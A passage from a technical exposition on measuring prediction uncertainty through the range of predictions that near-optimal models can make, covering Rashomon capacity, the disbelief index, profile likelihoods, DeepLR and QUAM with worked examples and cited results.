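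The *Laplace approximation* is a Bayesian route to the same formula. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the peak, whose spread matches the curvature there. For linear regression with a flat prior this is exact, and the range extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations in each direction. For a neural network, the gradient $g$ of the prediction with respect to the weights replaces $x_0$, and the curvature matrix $H$ of the negative log posterior replaces $X^\top X/\sigma^2$, which gives a half-width of about $\sqrt{2\Gamma\, g^\top H^{-1} g}$. The approximation describes only models near one peak, so if the "cat" classifier sits on one peak and the "dog" classifier on another, a Laplace approximation around the first does not cover the second.

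When the posterior has a single normal peak, the range and the average rank inputs in the same order, because the largest KL divergence from the fitted line's prediction within the plausible set is always $2\Gamma = 3.84$ times the posterior average divergence. The rankings can differ when the posterior has a small separate peak or a long tail, as in the lone dissenter example.

### A confident range that misses the truth

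Now suppose the true relationship is $y = \sin x$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Averaged over the noise, the fitted line has a slope of 0.886 and predicts about 4.4 at $x = 5$, with a half-width of 0.5. The true value there is −0.96, more than 11 half-widths from the prediction.

This can't be detected from the training data. Between −1 and 1, the line is never more than 0.045 from the sine curve, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. On average, the fitted line's log-likelihood is about 0.5 higher than the true curve's, because the line's two coefficients adapt to the noise. The true curve would usually be in the plausible set if the class included it. But the class contains only lines, and all the lines that fit predict a value between 4.0 and 4.9.

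The obvious repair is to allow more flexible curves:

| Input | Half-width, lines | Half-width, cubic polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.059 | 0.089 |
| $x = 1$ | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| $x = 5$ | 0.47 | 38 |

Within the range of the data, the choice between lines and cubics makes little difference. At $x = 5$, the cubics' predictions range from about −53 to 24, which includes the true value but is too wide to be a useful forecast. The data barely constrain the prediction at $x = 5$, and the range for lines was narrow because of the assumption that the relationship is a line.

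The same condition applies to any attempt to read disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) argue that where all the fitting classifiers agree, the remaining errors are aleatoric, provided that the class is complex enough for the data. The lines do not meet this condition. They agree at $x = 5$, but their error there is almost entirely epistemic.

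### Inner and outer bounds

For most models, no formula gives the range of predictions that fitting models can make, so one has to search for its ends. Finding a fitting model with a different prediction proves that the range extends at least that far, which gives an *inner bound*. An *outer bound* is a value that provably no fitting model in the class goes beyond. A failed search doesn't establish one, since it may have covered the wrong region or stopped too soon. Only a certified optimum can show that a prediction is secure, and then only within the class.

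Marx and colleagues obtain certificates for linear classifiers, which predict a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of a weighted sum $w^\top x$. To check the prediction for person $k$, they look for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the baseline $h_0$ on that person:

$$\min_{w,\,\ell} \sum_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad M\ell_i \ge \gamma - y_i\, w^\top x_i \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad h_0(x_k)\, w^\top x_k \le -\gamma, \qquad \ell_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

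Here $\gamma$ is a small positive margin and $M$ a large constant. A mistake on example $i$ makes the right-hand side of the first constraint positive, which forces $\ell_i$ to be 1, so the sum counts the mistakes. (A further constraint fixes the overall size of the weights.)

This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver divides the possibilities into branches and discards a branch once it can prove that nothing in it beats the best classifier found so far. As it runs, it also maintains a proven lower limit on the error of any contradicting classifier. Suppose the baseline's error rate is 32.7% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, so classifiers with an error of up to 33.7% qualify. If the solver finds a contradicting classifier with an error of 33.2%, qualifying classifiers disagree about the prediction. If it proves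 that every contradicting classifier has an error of at least 34%, all qualifying linear classifiers agree on the prediction. If time runs out when the best contradicting classifier has an error of 34.5% and the proven limit is 33%, the solver has not determined whether any qualifying classifier contradicts the baseline.

Solvers can produce such proofs for only a few model classes. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists sparse decision trees, sparse additive models and sparse scoring systems as classes whose plausible sets researchers can enumerate, while neural networks require a search. Even for linear classifiers, the exact programs are slow to solve. Ali and colleagues replace them with convex problems that can be solved up to 10,000 times faster, but these only approximate the exact programs, so the result is again an inner bound.

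### Counting conflicting predictions

Marx and colleagues use their programs to compute two measures for a whole dataset. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction some classifier in the ε-level set would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share that any single classifier in the set would reverse:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h}\, \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

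Ambiguity may use a different classifier for each person, so it is never smaller than discrepancy. In one of their examples, 100 points sit in equal groups at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. No straight line separates the labels. The tolerance is zero, so only the best linear classifiers count, and there are four, each getting a different corner wrong. Any two disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because, for every point, at least two of the four classifiers disagree.

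When there are only two labels, two classifiers disagree on a person only if exactly one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than their error rates combined. Discrepancy is therefore at most twice the baseline's error rate plus $\varepsilon$. Ambiguity can exceed this bound. If, for each of 1,000 people, the class contains a model that changes only that person's prediction, a tolerance of 0.1% is enough for an ambiguity of 100%.

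The real data were eight American datasets on recidivism, mostly on whether a defendant or released prisoner would be rearrested. At a tolerance of 1%, between 4% and 53% of people had conflicting predictions. One dataset, COMPAS, which ProPublica published, covers 5,380 people and has 18 features. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of its training data, and its predictions had an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. In a related dataset on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

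The researchers also tested a method that a practitioner might use without a solver. They fitted 1,100 penalised logistic regressions to the COMPAS data, varying the strength of the penalties, and compared those that performed about equally well. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the exact figures were 44% and 17%. The method therefore missed more than three quarters of the people whose predictions could change under another model that performed about equally well.

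### Ranges of predicted risk

Classifiers can agree on yes-or-no labels but disagree on probabilities. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two classifiers that give the same label to each of 400 synthetic examples, with almost equal losses (0.41 and 0.42). For one example, the first predicts a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%. The paper defines a person's *viable prediction range* as the lowest and highest risk that any competing model assigns to them.

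For logistic regression, refitting gives the range of risks that fitting models can assign to a person. For each person and each value on a grid from 1% to 99%, a refit finds the model with the lowest loss among those that push the person's risk to that value or beyond. If that loss is within the tolerance, the model is kept and the value passes. The problem is convex, so each refit reaches its true optimum. The values that pass give an inner bound on the range, and the first value that fails gives an outer one. If 60% passes and 70% fails, the upper end of the range is between them.

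Ambiguity and discrepancy carry over once somebody decides how large a change counts as a conflict. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used 20 percentage points, with a tolerance of 0.01 in mean loss:

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every person in the sleep apnea data, some competing model changes the estimated risk by at least 20 percentage points, but no single model does this to more than 1.2% of people. Part of this gap follows from the limit on training loss. For logistic regression without a penalty, the rise in mean training loss equals the mean KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the training data. Two risks that differ by 0.2 have a KL divergence of at least $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$. With a slack of 0.01, one model can therefore move at most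 $0.01/0.08 = 12.5\%$ of the training set that far, whatever the data. This bound still allows different models to move different people. High ambiguity with low discrepancy suggests that the dissenting models are largely specific to individuals, rather than based on a different account of the whole dataset.

The tolerance is also loose by the standard of confidence intervals. On 1,000 people, a tolerance of 0.01 in mean loss allows total log-likelihood to drop by 10. The width of a range grows roughly with the square root of the tolerance, so the ranges would be about 2.3 times as wide as 95% confidence intervals. Some of the 95.8% is due to this loose tolerance.

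The tolerance has less effect on which people have wide ranges. In synthetic data, ambiguity was highest for outliers close to the boundary between the classes, and it rose from 1% to 21% as the classes overlapped more. In the real data, fewer than 10% of the examples with more than 20 duplicates were ambiguous. Duplicates also narrow the range in linear regression, where the half-width for an input that occurs $k$ times is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\Gamma/k}$. People from small groups have fewer near-duplicates, and a synthetic minority group was more ambiguous than the majority. For predicted risk of rearrest, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African-Americans. Marx and colleagues found the opposite order for the last two groups for violent crime, so how much a group is affected depends on the outcome and the measure.

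### Rashomon capacity and neural networks

With more than two classes, a prediction is a list of probabilities and has no single lowest and highest value. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, measure the spread of such lists with a quantity closely related to the epistemic part of (a). For any weighting $P$ of the plausible models, take the average KL divergence between their predictions $h(x)$ and the central distribution $q$ that minimises it. Then choose the weighting that makes the result as large as possible:

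$$C(x) = \sup_{P}\, \inf_{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x) \,\|\, q\big), \qquad \text{Rashomon capacity} = 2^{C(x)},$$

with logarithms to base 2. The best $q$ is the weighted average prediction, so under posterior weights the inner part is exactly the epistemic term of (a). Rashomon capacity replaces those weights with the worst case. It equals 1 if all the models predict the same thing. Its maximum is the number of classes, which it reaches if every class has a plausible model that is certain of it.

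For the 1,000 models of the patient's risk, posterior weights would give a value of 1.003. The capacity uses the worst-case weights, which put half the weight on the dissenting model, and is 1.64 out of a possible 2. Moderate disagreements give low values. Predictions of 50% and 10% have a capacity of only 1.11, but Hsu and Calmon warn that a capacity above 1.1 may already be a significant difference in practice.

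They also prove that, for each input, reaching the capacity takes no more models than there are classes. With two classes, the models at the two ends of the range are enough. One can therefore search for one extreme model per class instead of mapping the whole plausible set.

Hsu and Calmon's search, adversarial weight perturbation, starts from a trained network. It takes gradient steps on the weights to raise the probability of a given class for a given input, and stops when the loss on a set of labelled examples exceeds the limit. They compared it with retraining from different random starts (up to 100 networks per dataset) on income, recidivism and school-performance data and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Perturbation found higher capacities than retraining did. The result is still an inner bound, as they stress, because no solver certifies the optimum for a neural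 network.

Someone who tried only two other search methods on the recidivism and school data might have wrongly concluded that the predictions were secure. Retraining with a flipped label for the example in question produced very little spread, because the network mostly ignored the one wrong label. Taking steps based only on the signs of the gradients raised the loss so much that most of the resulting networks no longer fit the data well enough to qualify.

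Retraining can also find large conflicts if one trains enough networks. Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 networks on COMPAS. The lowest loss was 0.68, and they kept the networks with a loss below 0.685. For one 49-year-old defendant, these networks' scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.89.

Later work has made the search faster, but it is still approximate. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) samples alternative models by applying dropout to a trained network and reports speedups of 20 to 5,000 times. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) still uses adversarial weight perturbation for neural networks because computing the full Rashomon set is infeasible.

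The number of fitting models is a poor guide to how much they disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the data, the dropout pattern or all three. On tabular data, varying only the starting weights left the fewest networks within a given tolerance of the best, but these disagreed the most. The image networks gave conflicting labels to up to about 50% of test images on CIFAR-10, and typically to under 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. These figures are also inner bounds.

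A larger model class does not always produce more disagreement when the tolerance is relative to the best model. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) compares plausible sets built from several classes at once, including decision trees, boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and linear models, with sets made up only of sparse decision trees. The tree-only sets tended to have higher Rashomon capacity, but their members predicted worse. Adding stronger classes lowered the best loss and so tightened the cutoff, which excluded all the sparse trees on two of the three datasets shown in detail. On COMPAS, however, the mixed set had higher capacity and its members predicted better, so searching only among trees had missed disagreement among better models.

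## Forcing a different answer and measuring the loss of fit

A search for the ends of a prediction range fixes the allowed loss of fit and looks for the most extreme prediction within that limit. The reverse approach fixes the prediction at the input of interest, refits the model under that constraint, and measures how much worse it fits the training data. The smaller the loss of fit, the less the data support the original answer.

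For a given slack, both directions give the same range, since a value belongs to the range exactly when the best-fitting model that predicts it stays within the slack. But forcing a different answer gives a loss of fit for each input without first choosing a slack, so one can rank inputs by that loss and pick the cutoff afterwards.

### The disbelief index

In 2011, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, defined this loss of fit for classifiers with two labels. Let $\hat{R}(h)$ be a classifier's error rate on the training data, $\hat{h}$ the classifier in the class with the lowest error rate, and $\tilde{h}_x$ the best one among those that give the input $x$ the opposite label. The *disbelief index* is

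$$D(x) = \hat{R}(\tilde{h}_x) - \hat{R}(\hat{h}).$$

A large value is a reason to disbelieve the opposite label.

In this example, ten training points lie on a line, with negative labels at 1 to 5 and positive labels at 11 to 15. One class of classifiers predicts "positive" above a single threshold. Another predicts "positive" inside an interval with two free ends.

| Input | Disbelief index, thresholds | Disbelief index, intervals |
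|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 |

At 8, both model classes can predict either label without making a mistake. At 13, flipping the label means misclassifying three of the ten points. At 20, well beyond the data, a threshold classifier can predict "negative" only by misclassifying all five positive points, whereas an interval classifier can avoid those errors by ending its interval before 20. A rigid model class can therefore produce a high index where there are no data.

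El-Yaniv and Wiener wanted the index for *selective prediction*, in which a classifier answers only where its uncertainty is low and abstains elsewhere. Their rule is to answer only if $D(x)$ exceeds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d} + \ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right)}{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is a failure probability that the user picks, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) prove in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every answer under this rule matches the answer of $h^*$, the classifier in the class with the lowest true error.

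To prove this, let $\sigma$ be half the threshold. With high probability, the training errors of both $\hat{h}$ and $h^*$ are within $\sigma$ of their true errors. The true error of $h^*$ is no higher than that of $\hat{h}$, so its training error can exceed that of $\hat{h}$ by at most $2\sigma$. If $h^*$ gave $x$ the opposite label, $D(x)$ would be at most $2\sigma$, so the rule would abstain.

The result requires that the training examples be independent draws from one distribution and that the VC dimension be finite. The class need not contain the true model, so the result guarantees only agreement with $h^*$, which may itself be wrong. The agreement extends to unfamiliar inputs but is much less useful there, because $h^*$ is the best classifier only for inputs like the training data. For example, any label that $h^*$ gives the lion is wrong.

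A rule that always abstained would also satisfy the guarantee. To show that abstentions become rare as the data grow, Wiener and El-Yaniv need further conditions. One is that classifiers almost as accurate as $h^*$ make almost the same predictions as $h^*$. The example with four groups at the corners of a square violates this condition, because four linear classifiers tie for the lowest error and disagree widely. When the condition holds and the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions, the share of inputs that a linear classifier rejects falls to zero.

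The threshold is very loose. For straight-line boundaries in the plane ($d = 3$) and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 11 percentage points of training error with 100,000 examples and about 4 with a million. With 100 examples it is above 100 percentage points, so the rule would reject every input. In practice, the index is more useful for ranking inputs than for certifying them.

Even the ranking requires approximation, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general. The mixed-integer program of Marx and colleagues solves the same constrained problem exactly, but slowly. El-Yaniv and Wiener used a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and set the penalty for training mistakes high enough to nearly minimise them. To force a label, they added the test input with the opposite label and ten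 times the weight of all the training examples combined. The weight matters, since when Hsu and Calmon retrained networks with one flipped label, the flipped label usually had little effect. The index also varied a lot with the training sample, so El-Yaniv and Wiener took its median over 11 random resamples.

The tests compared the disbelief index with the usual practice of rejecting the inputs closest to the decision boundary, using six medical datasets, 100 training examples at a time and 500 repetitions. With linear boundaries, the index did significantly better on five datasets, and there was no clear difference on the sixth, hepatitis. On the Pima diabetes data, rejection by distance never brought the error below 8%, however many inputs were rejected, while rejection by the index brought it steadily down to zero. Unlike distance from the boundary, the index reflects how many training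 points are nearby, because flipping a label in a dense region also forces mistakes on the neighbours.

### Profile likelihoods for predictions

Hydrologists were doing something similar for numerical predictions in the 1980s. Vecchia and Cooley's 1987 method finds the highest and lowest values of a prediction among all parameter settings whose fit to the measurements stays within a limit. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for a steady-state leaky aquifer groundwater flow model* (1996) applied it to a model of 450 km² of aquifer. Intervals that treated the model as linear were often inaccurate. For the predicted water levels, they were not always too narrow, contrary to a common assumption.

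In *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2012) fix the prediction instead. Their *prediction profile likelihood* is the highest log-likelihood that any model reaches while predicting the value $z$. The likelihood-ratio statistic $T(z)$ is twice the gap between this value and the overall maximum log-likelihood, and its 95% cutoff is 3.84. Only the predicted value has to be scanned, however many parameters the model has.

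In one of their examples, substance A turns into B and B into C, and only C can be measured. Eleven noisy measurements of C spread over 100 time units gave a bounded interval for the amount of A. When the eleven measurements covered only the first 20 time units, while C was still rising, the profile became flat. Larger and larger amounts of A fitted about equally well, so the interval had no upper limit.

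Holding a prediction at exactly $z$ while optimising everything else is numerically difficult. Kreutz and colleagues instead add an imaginary measurement of $z$ to the data and fit the model in the ordinary way. The fitted model usually predicts a compromise, $z'$, between $z$ and the original prediction. Every model that predicts $z'$ incurs the same penalty for missing $z$, so the fitted model, which minimises the total loss, fits the real data at least as well as any of them. Subtracting the penalty therefore gives the exact profile at $z'$. This justifies adding the test input to the training set with a made-up label, as long as the loss of fit is measured on the real data alone.

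Forcing a different answer can reveal uncertainty that resampling the data misses. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, estimate how much a prediction would change if the model had been fitted to other data from the same distribution, using derivatives of the loss to avoid refitting. This works well where the data determine the model, but not in the earlier example, where the model is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and $x_2 = 0$ in every training example. Resampled datasets also have $x_2 = 0$, so $w_2$ never changes, and the estimate includes no uncertainty from $w_2$ even at a new input with a large $x_2$. A forced refit can change $w_2$ as much as necessary without fitting the data any worse.

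### How DeepLR forces a network's answer

Sluijterman and colleagues built DeepLR to approximate this profile for neural networks. For a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, and a test input $x_0$, the procedure is:

1. Train a network on $n$ examples as usual, and record its predictions at all the training inputs.
2. Make two copies of it. Give each a new training set, in which the recorded predictions replace the labels, and add $x_0$ with the label 1 for one copy and 0 for the other.
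3. Include $x_0$ not once but $2n/B$ times, where $B$ is the batch size (the number of examples per training step), and divide the loss on each repeat by the number of repeats.
4. Train both copies with the original settings.
5. For each candidate probability $c$ above the original prediction, mix the outputs of the original network and the copy trained towards 1, as $(1-\lambda)\hat{f} + \lambda f_+$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the mixture predicts $c$ at $x_0$. For values below the original prediction, use the other copy.
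6. Apply the same mixture to the whole training set and compute its likelihood on the real labels. Keep $c$ if twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 3.84.

The values that pass form the interval. For regression, the forced targets are one unit above and below the original prediction on the normalised outcome scale.

The repeats in step 3 make training more stable. If $x_0$ occurred only once, the result would depend heavily on which batch contained it. With 80 examples and batches of 32, there are five repeats, so every batch contains about two. Each has a fifth of the usual weight, so the five together count as one example, which is much less weight than El-Yaniv and Wiener used. Mixing the outputs in step 5 avoids training a separate network for every value of $c$, which could easily take ten or more runs.

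For linear regression with known noise, these shortcuts give the exact answer. The residuals of the least-squares fit are orthogonal to the features, so staying close to the recorded predictions is equivalent to fitting the real data. The best weights for each forced value lie on a straight line in weight space, so mixing two fits stays on that line. How far one forced point at $x_0$ moves the fit depends on $h = x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0$, which also sets the width of the prediction range. A target one unit above the fitted value raises the prediction at $x_0$ by $h/(1+h)$. With 11 evenly spaced training points on $[-1, 1]$, the increase is 0.08 at $x = 0$ and 0.85 at $x = 5$.

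For a neural network neither shortcut is exact.

### What the intervals looked like

Sluijterman and colleagues started with one-dimensional problems where they knew the truth. In the regression example, 80 noisy points followed the curve $y = 2x^2$, with a gap between −0.2 and 0.2 where the network's fit was biased. DeepLR's interval there extended further toward the true curve, while the interval from an ensemble of ten networks was symmetric around the biased fit. In a classification example with a gap between two groups of points, the ensemble's members all made similar predictions in the gap, so their interval was far too narrow. MC dropout's interval didn't widen in the gap either.

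The *two moons* dataset consists of two interleaving half circles of points, one per class. Using 80 points and a network with three hidden layers of 30 units, DeepLR gave a 95% interval of $[0, 1]$ for the class probability in regions far from the data, so the data did not rule out either class there. The ensemble and MC dropout both gave highly certain predictions in two corners of the plane that contained no data. The ensemble's members had all extrapolated in the same direction.

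One experiment with handwritten zeros and ones tested how the intervals changed as an image of a one was rotated. At 30 degrees, all three methods still gave very narrow intervals. At 60 degrees, DeepLR's interval was wide, while the other two methods' predictions remained fairly certain. At 90 degrees, DeepLR's interval ran from 0.05 to 1.00. A one lying on its side uses pixels that the training images almost never use, so a network can change its answer for that image without changing its other answers much.

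In a first test on adversarial examples, the researchers altered two test photographs so that a classifier of planes and cars, which had been confident about both, misclassified them. The interval for the probability of "car" widened from 0.01–0.14 to 0.57–1.00 for one photograph and from 0.82–0.99 to 0.00–0.77 for the other. Although wider, the first photograph's new interval limits the right answer, "plane", to a probability of at most 43%. Two images are too few to show that the method detects such attacks in general.

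Sluijterman (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, added a classifier that detects brain tumours, retraining only parts of the network to save time. These are the intervals for the probability of a tumour on four of the images:

| Image | DeepLR | Ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test image | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.62 | 0.00–0.72 |
| Second test image | 0.94–0.99 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.53–1.00 |
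| First out-of-distribution image | 0.02–0.82 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.00–0.25 |
| Second out-of-distribution image | 0.00–0.93 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.00–0.43 |

Here the ensemble handled the out-of-distribution images well, giving them even wider intervals than DeepLR did. DeepLR did better than the ensemble on familiar images, particularly the first test image, where its interval was much narrower than the ensemble's. MC dropout wrongly assigned less uncertainty to the first out-of-distribution image than to the first test image.

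All the image results are individual examples like these. They show the intervals tend to widen where they should, but don't give an error rate for DeepLR as a detector of bad predictions.

### Whether 95% means 95%

Nobody knows the true class probability for a photograph, so the image experiments can't measure how often DeepLR's 95% intervals contain it. The 95% figure comes from theory that relies on several assumptions.

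The first assumption is that training can reach the true model. If it can't, Sluijterman and colleagues say, the intervals "will surely be wrong". The straight lines fitted to a sine curve were an example. A wrong assumption about the noise can cause the same problem.

The cutoff of 3.84 also requires $T$ to follow a chi-squared distribution at the true value. Sluijterman and colleagues simulated this for the regression example, where the truth is known, using 100 new datasets and four test inputs. The inputs, ±0.5 and ±0.9, all lie in regions with data, so the simulation did not test the gap or inputs beyond the data, where the method is supposed to be most useful. With 100 datasets, an estimated coverage of 95% also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the distribution is wrong, they say, the intervals should still be wider in the right places, but one can no longer read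 them as 95% intervals.

DeepLR's approximations can make an interval too narrow or too wide. If training leaves a forced copy short of the best achievable fit, part of its loss comes from poor optimisation rather than the forced answer. This makes the interval too narrow, which is the dangerous error for a safety check. The interval can be too wide because a mixture of two networks' outputs need not be the output of any network in the class, and may fit better than every network that predicts $c$. In Sluijterman's simulation, the estimated statistic could be negative, meaning that the mixture fitted the training data better than the supposedly best network, and he set such values to zero.

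Mixing is safer in one respect, because a classifier's training loss is a convex function of its outputs. The loss of a mixture is therefore never higher than the weighted average of the two networks' losses. So if a forced copy passes the test, every value between its prediction and the original one passes too.

Random variation between training runs is a bigger problem with larger datasets. On 60,000 images, the 95% cutoff corresponds to a rise in mean loss of only 0.000032, and retraining can easily change the loss by more than that for reasons unrelated to $x_0$. Starting from a copy of the original network reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Sluijterman and colleagues report that repeated runs give slightly different intervals, especially with larger datasets.

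### Cost and related methods

DeepLR adds no computation to the original training, but it requires training two more networks for every new input. An ensemble takes five to ten networks in total and can then handle any number of inputs. DeepLR therefore needs less computation for a single input but is impractical for a stream of them, since 1,000 inputs would take 2,000 training runs. Sluijterman and colleagues say that a self-driving car approaching a crossing can't wait an hour for an uncertainty estimate, but a doctor with one difficult case, or an astrophysicist who needs a handful of intervals, might accept the delay.

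The approach suits models that are quick to train. Sluijterman also applied it to XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and retrained the model from scratch for each forced answer. XGBoost has no random starting weights and uses no batches, so retraining it avoids much of the variation that affects neural networks.

DeepLR doesn't extend easily to more than two classes, because there are then many directions in which to push a prediction and mixing along one line no longer covers them. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) uses a related score that works for any number of classes. Add the test input to the training set with each possible label in turn, refit each time, and take the probability that each refitted model gives to its own added label. The score is the logarithm of the sum:

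$$\Gamma(x) = \log \sum_{y} p_{y}(y \mid x),$$

where $p_y$ is the model refitted with the label $y$. Suppose that the refits give the lion's added label a probability of 0.99 whether it is "cat" or "dog". The score is then 0.683, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two classes. For an ordinary cat, where the refit with "dog" might still give "dog" only 5%, it is about 0.04.

For a single-layer network, a formula replaces the refits, but it fails in the case of most interest here. If the input is so far from the decision boundary that the original network gives one label a probability of 1, the score is zero, even if the input is very different from the training data.

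## Searching for a model that fits the data but disagrees: QUAM

DeepLR trains two new networks for every input and doesn't extend easily beyond two classes. QUAM works for any number of classes. It starts from the trained network and uses gradient steps on the weights to change the prediction for one input while keeping the fit to the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues then combine the models produced along the way into an uncertainty score, meant to estimate the epistemic part of question (b).

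### The constrained problem

The formal definition of a *(γ, Λ)-adversarial* model sets a slack $\gamma$ in log posterior and a minimum divergence $\Lambda$. The search does not use $\Lambda$. It looks for the largest divergence that the slack permits, and one can check afterwards whether that reaches $\Lambda$. With $\delta$ for the change in the weights, the problem is

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, w + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(w + \delta \mid \mathcal{D}) \le \gamma.$$

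The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted changes, for example only those to the last layer.

Ordinary gradient descent has no way of respecting a constraint, so QUAM moves it into the objective with a weight $c \ge 0$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, w + \delta)\big) + c\,\big(\log p(w + \delta \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) + \gamma\big).$$

By the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker theorem, the gradient of this new objective is zero at the constrained solution for some weight $c^*$. Either the log posterior has fallen by exactly $\gamma$ there, or $c^*$ is zero and the limit makes no difference. Raising $\gamma$ slightly increases the greatest possible divergence by about $c^*$ times the change in $\gamma$.

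For linear regression with known noise and a flat prior, $c^*$ equals $h = x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0$, which also sets the width of the prediction range. For the line fitted to 11 evenly spaced points on $[-1, 1]$, $h$ is 0.09 at $x = 0$ and 5.8 at $x = 5$. Lowering the log-likelihood by one unit therefore allows over 60 times as much divergence at $x = 5$ as at $x = 0$.

In the same example, no fixed value of $c$ stops the search at the limit, because divergence and loss of fit both grow with the square of the change in the weights. At $x = 5$, if $c$ is below 5.8, the objective keeps improving as the model moves away from the reference model, and if $c$ is above 5.8, any move makes it worse. QUAM therefore raises $c$ during the search, so the model can first move away and then recover its fit.

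### The algorithm

The search measures fit by the mean training loss instead of the log posterior. It goes as follows:

1. Compute the reference model's mean loss on the training set, $L_{\text{ref}}$. Set both the working model $\tilde{w}$ and the stored model $\check{w}$ to the reference model $w$, and set $c$ to a starting value $c_0$.
2. Compute the fit term $L_{\text{pen}}$, which is the working model's mean training loss minus $(L_{\text{ref}} + \gamma)$. It is zero or negative if the model is within the slack.
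3. Compute the disagreement term $L_{\text{adv}} = -D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, \tilde{w})\big)$.
4. Add them to get $L = L_{\text{adv}} + c\,L_{\text{pen}}$.
5. Change the weights of $\tilde{w}$ to reduce $L$.
6. If the new $\tilde{w}$ is within the slack and disagrees more than any earlier model that was, store it as $\check{w}$.
7. Raise $c$ and go back to step 2. After $M$ rounds, return $\check{w}$.

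The printed algorithm has a sign error in step 6. It keeps a model if $L_{\text{adv}}$ is "larger than all previous", but $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the *negative* divergence. It is zero for the reference model and lower for every model that disagrees with it, so the algorithm as written would always return the reference model. Step 6 should instead keep a model if $L_{\text{adv}}$ is smaller than all previous values, which means the divergence is larger. The algorithm also has to recompute both terms after step 5, since the values from steps 2 and 3 were computed before the weights changed.

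The slack $\gamma$ does not affect the path of the printed search. Both $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $\gamma$ are constants in $L$, so they drop out of the gradient, and $\gamma$ only determines which models on the path qualify in step 6. With a textbook penalty, which applies only while a model violates the constraint, the path would depend on $\gamma$. The printed objective also favours models that fit better than the constraint requires.

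On MNIST, Schweighofer and colleagues started $c$ at 6 and doubled it every 14 gradient steps, for two passes through the training set. If each batch held 512 images, this would take 234 steps and $c$ would end near 400,000. On ImageNet, they started it at 1 and increased it by 1% per step, reaching only 2.7 after 100 steps.

### One search per class

When Schweighofer and colleagues ran the algorithm in this form, repeated searches found models that made similar predictions. Often the model had just become more confident in the class that the reference model already predicted.

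The KL divergence can be as large for a model that is more confident in the same answer as for one that doubts it. Suppose the reference model gives "cat" a probability of 90%. Its divergence from a model that assigns 50% is 0.368, and its divergence from one that assigns 99.9% is 0.367. The search therefore scores the two models almost equally, and extra confidence is probably easier to add without hurting the fit.

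QUAM addresses this by running a separate search for each class $k$, replacing the disagreement term with $-\log p(k \mid x, \tilde{w})$, the ordinary training loss for an input labelled $k$. The idea comes from *targeted* adversarial attacks, which are designed to cause a particular wrong answer rather than just any wrong answer (*untargeted*). QUAM therefore needs two searches for a cat-and-dog classifier and 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier.

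With this change, the search becomes a forced refit. Multiplying the objective by $N/c$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, and dropping the constants gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\tilde{w}) + \frac{N}{c}\,\big(-\log p(k \mid x, \tilde{w})\big),$$

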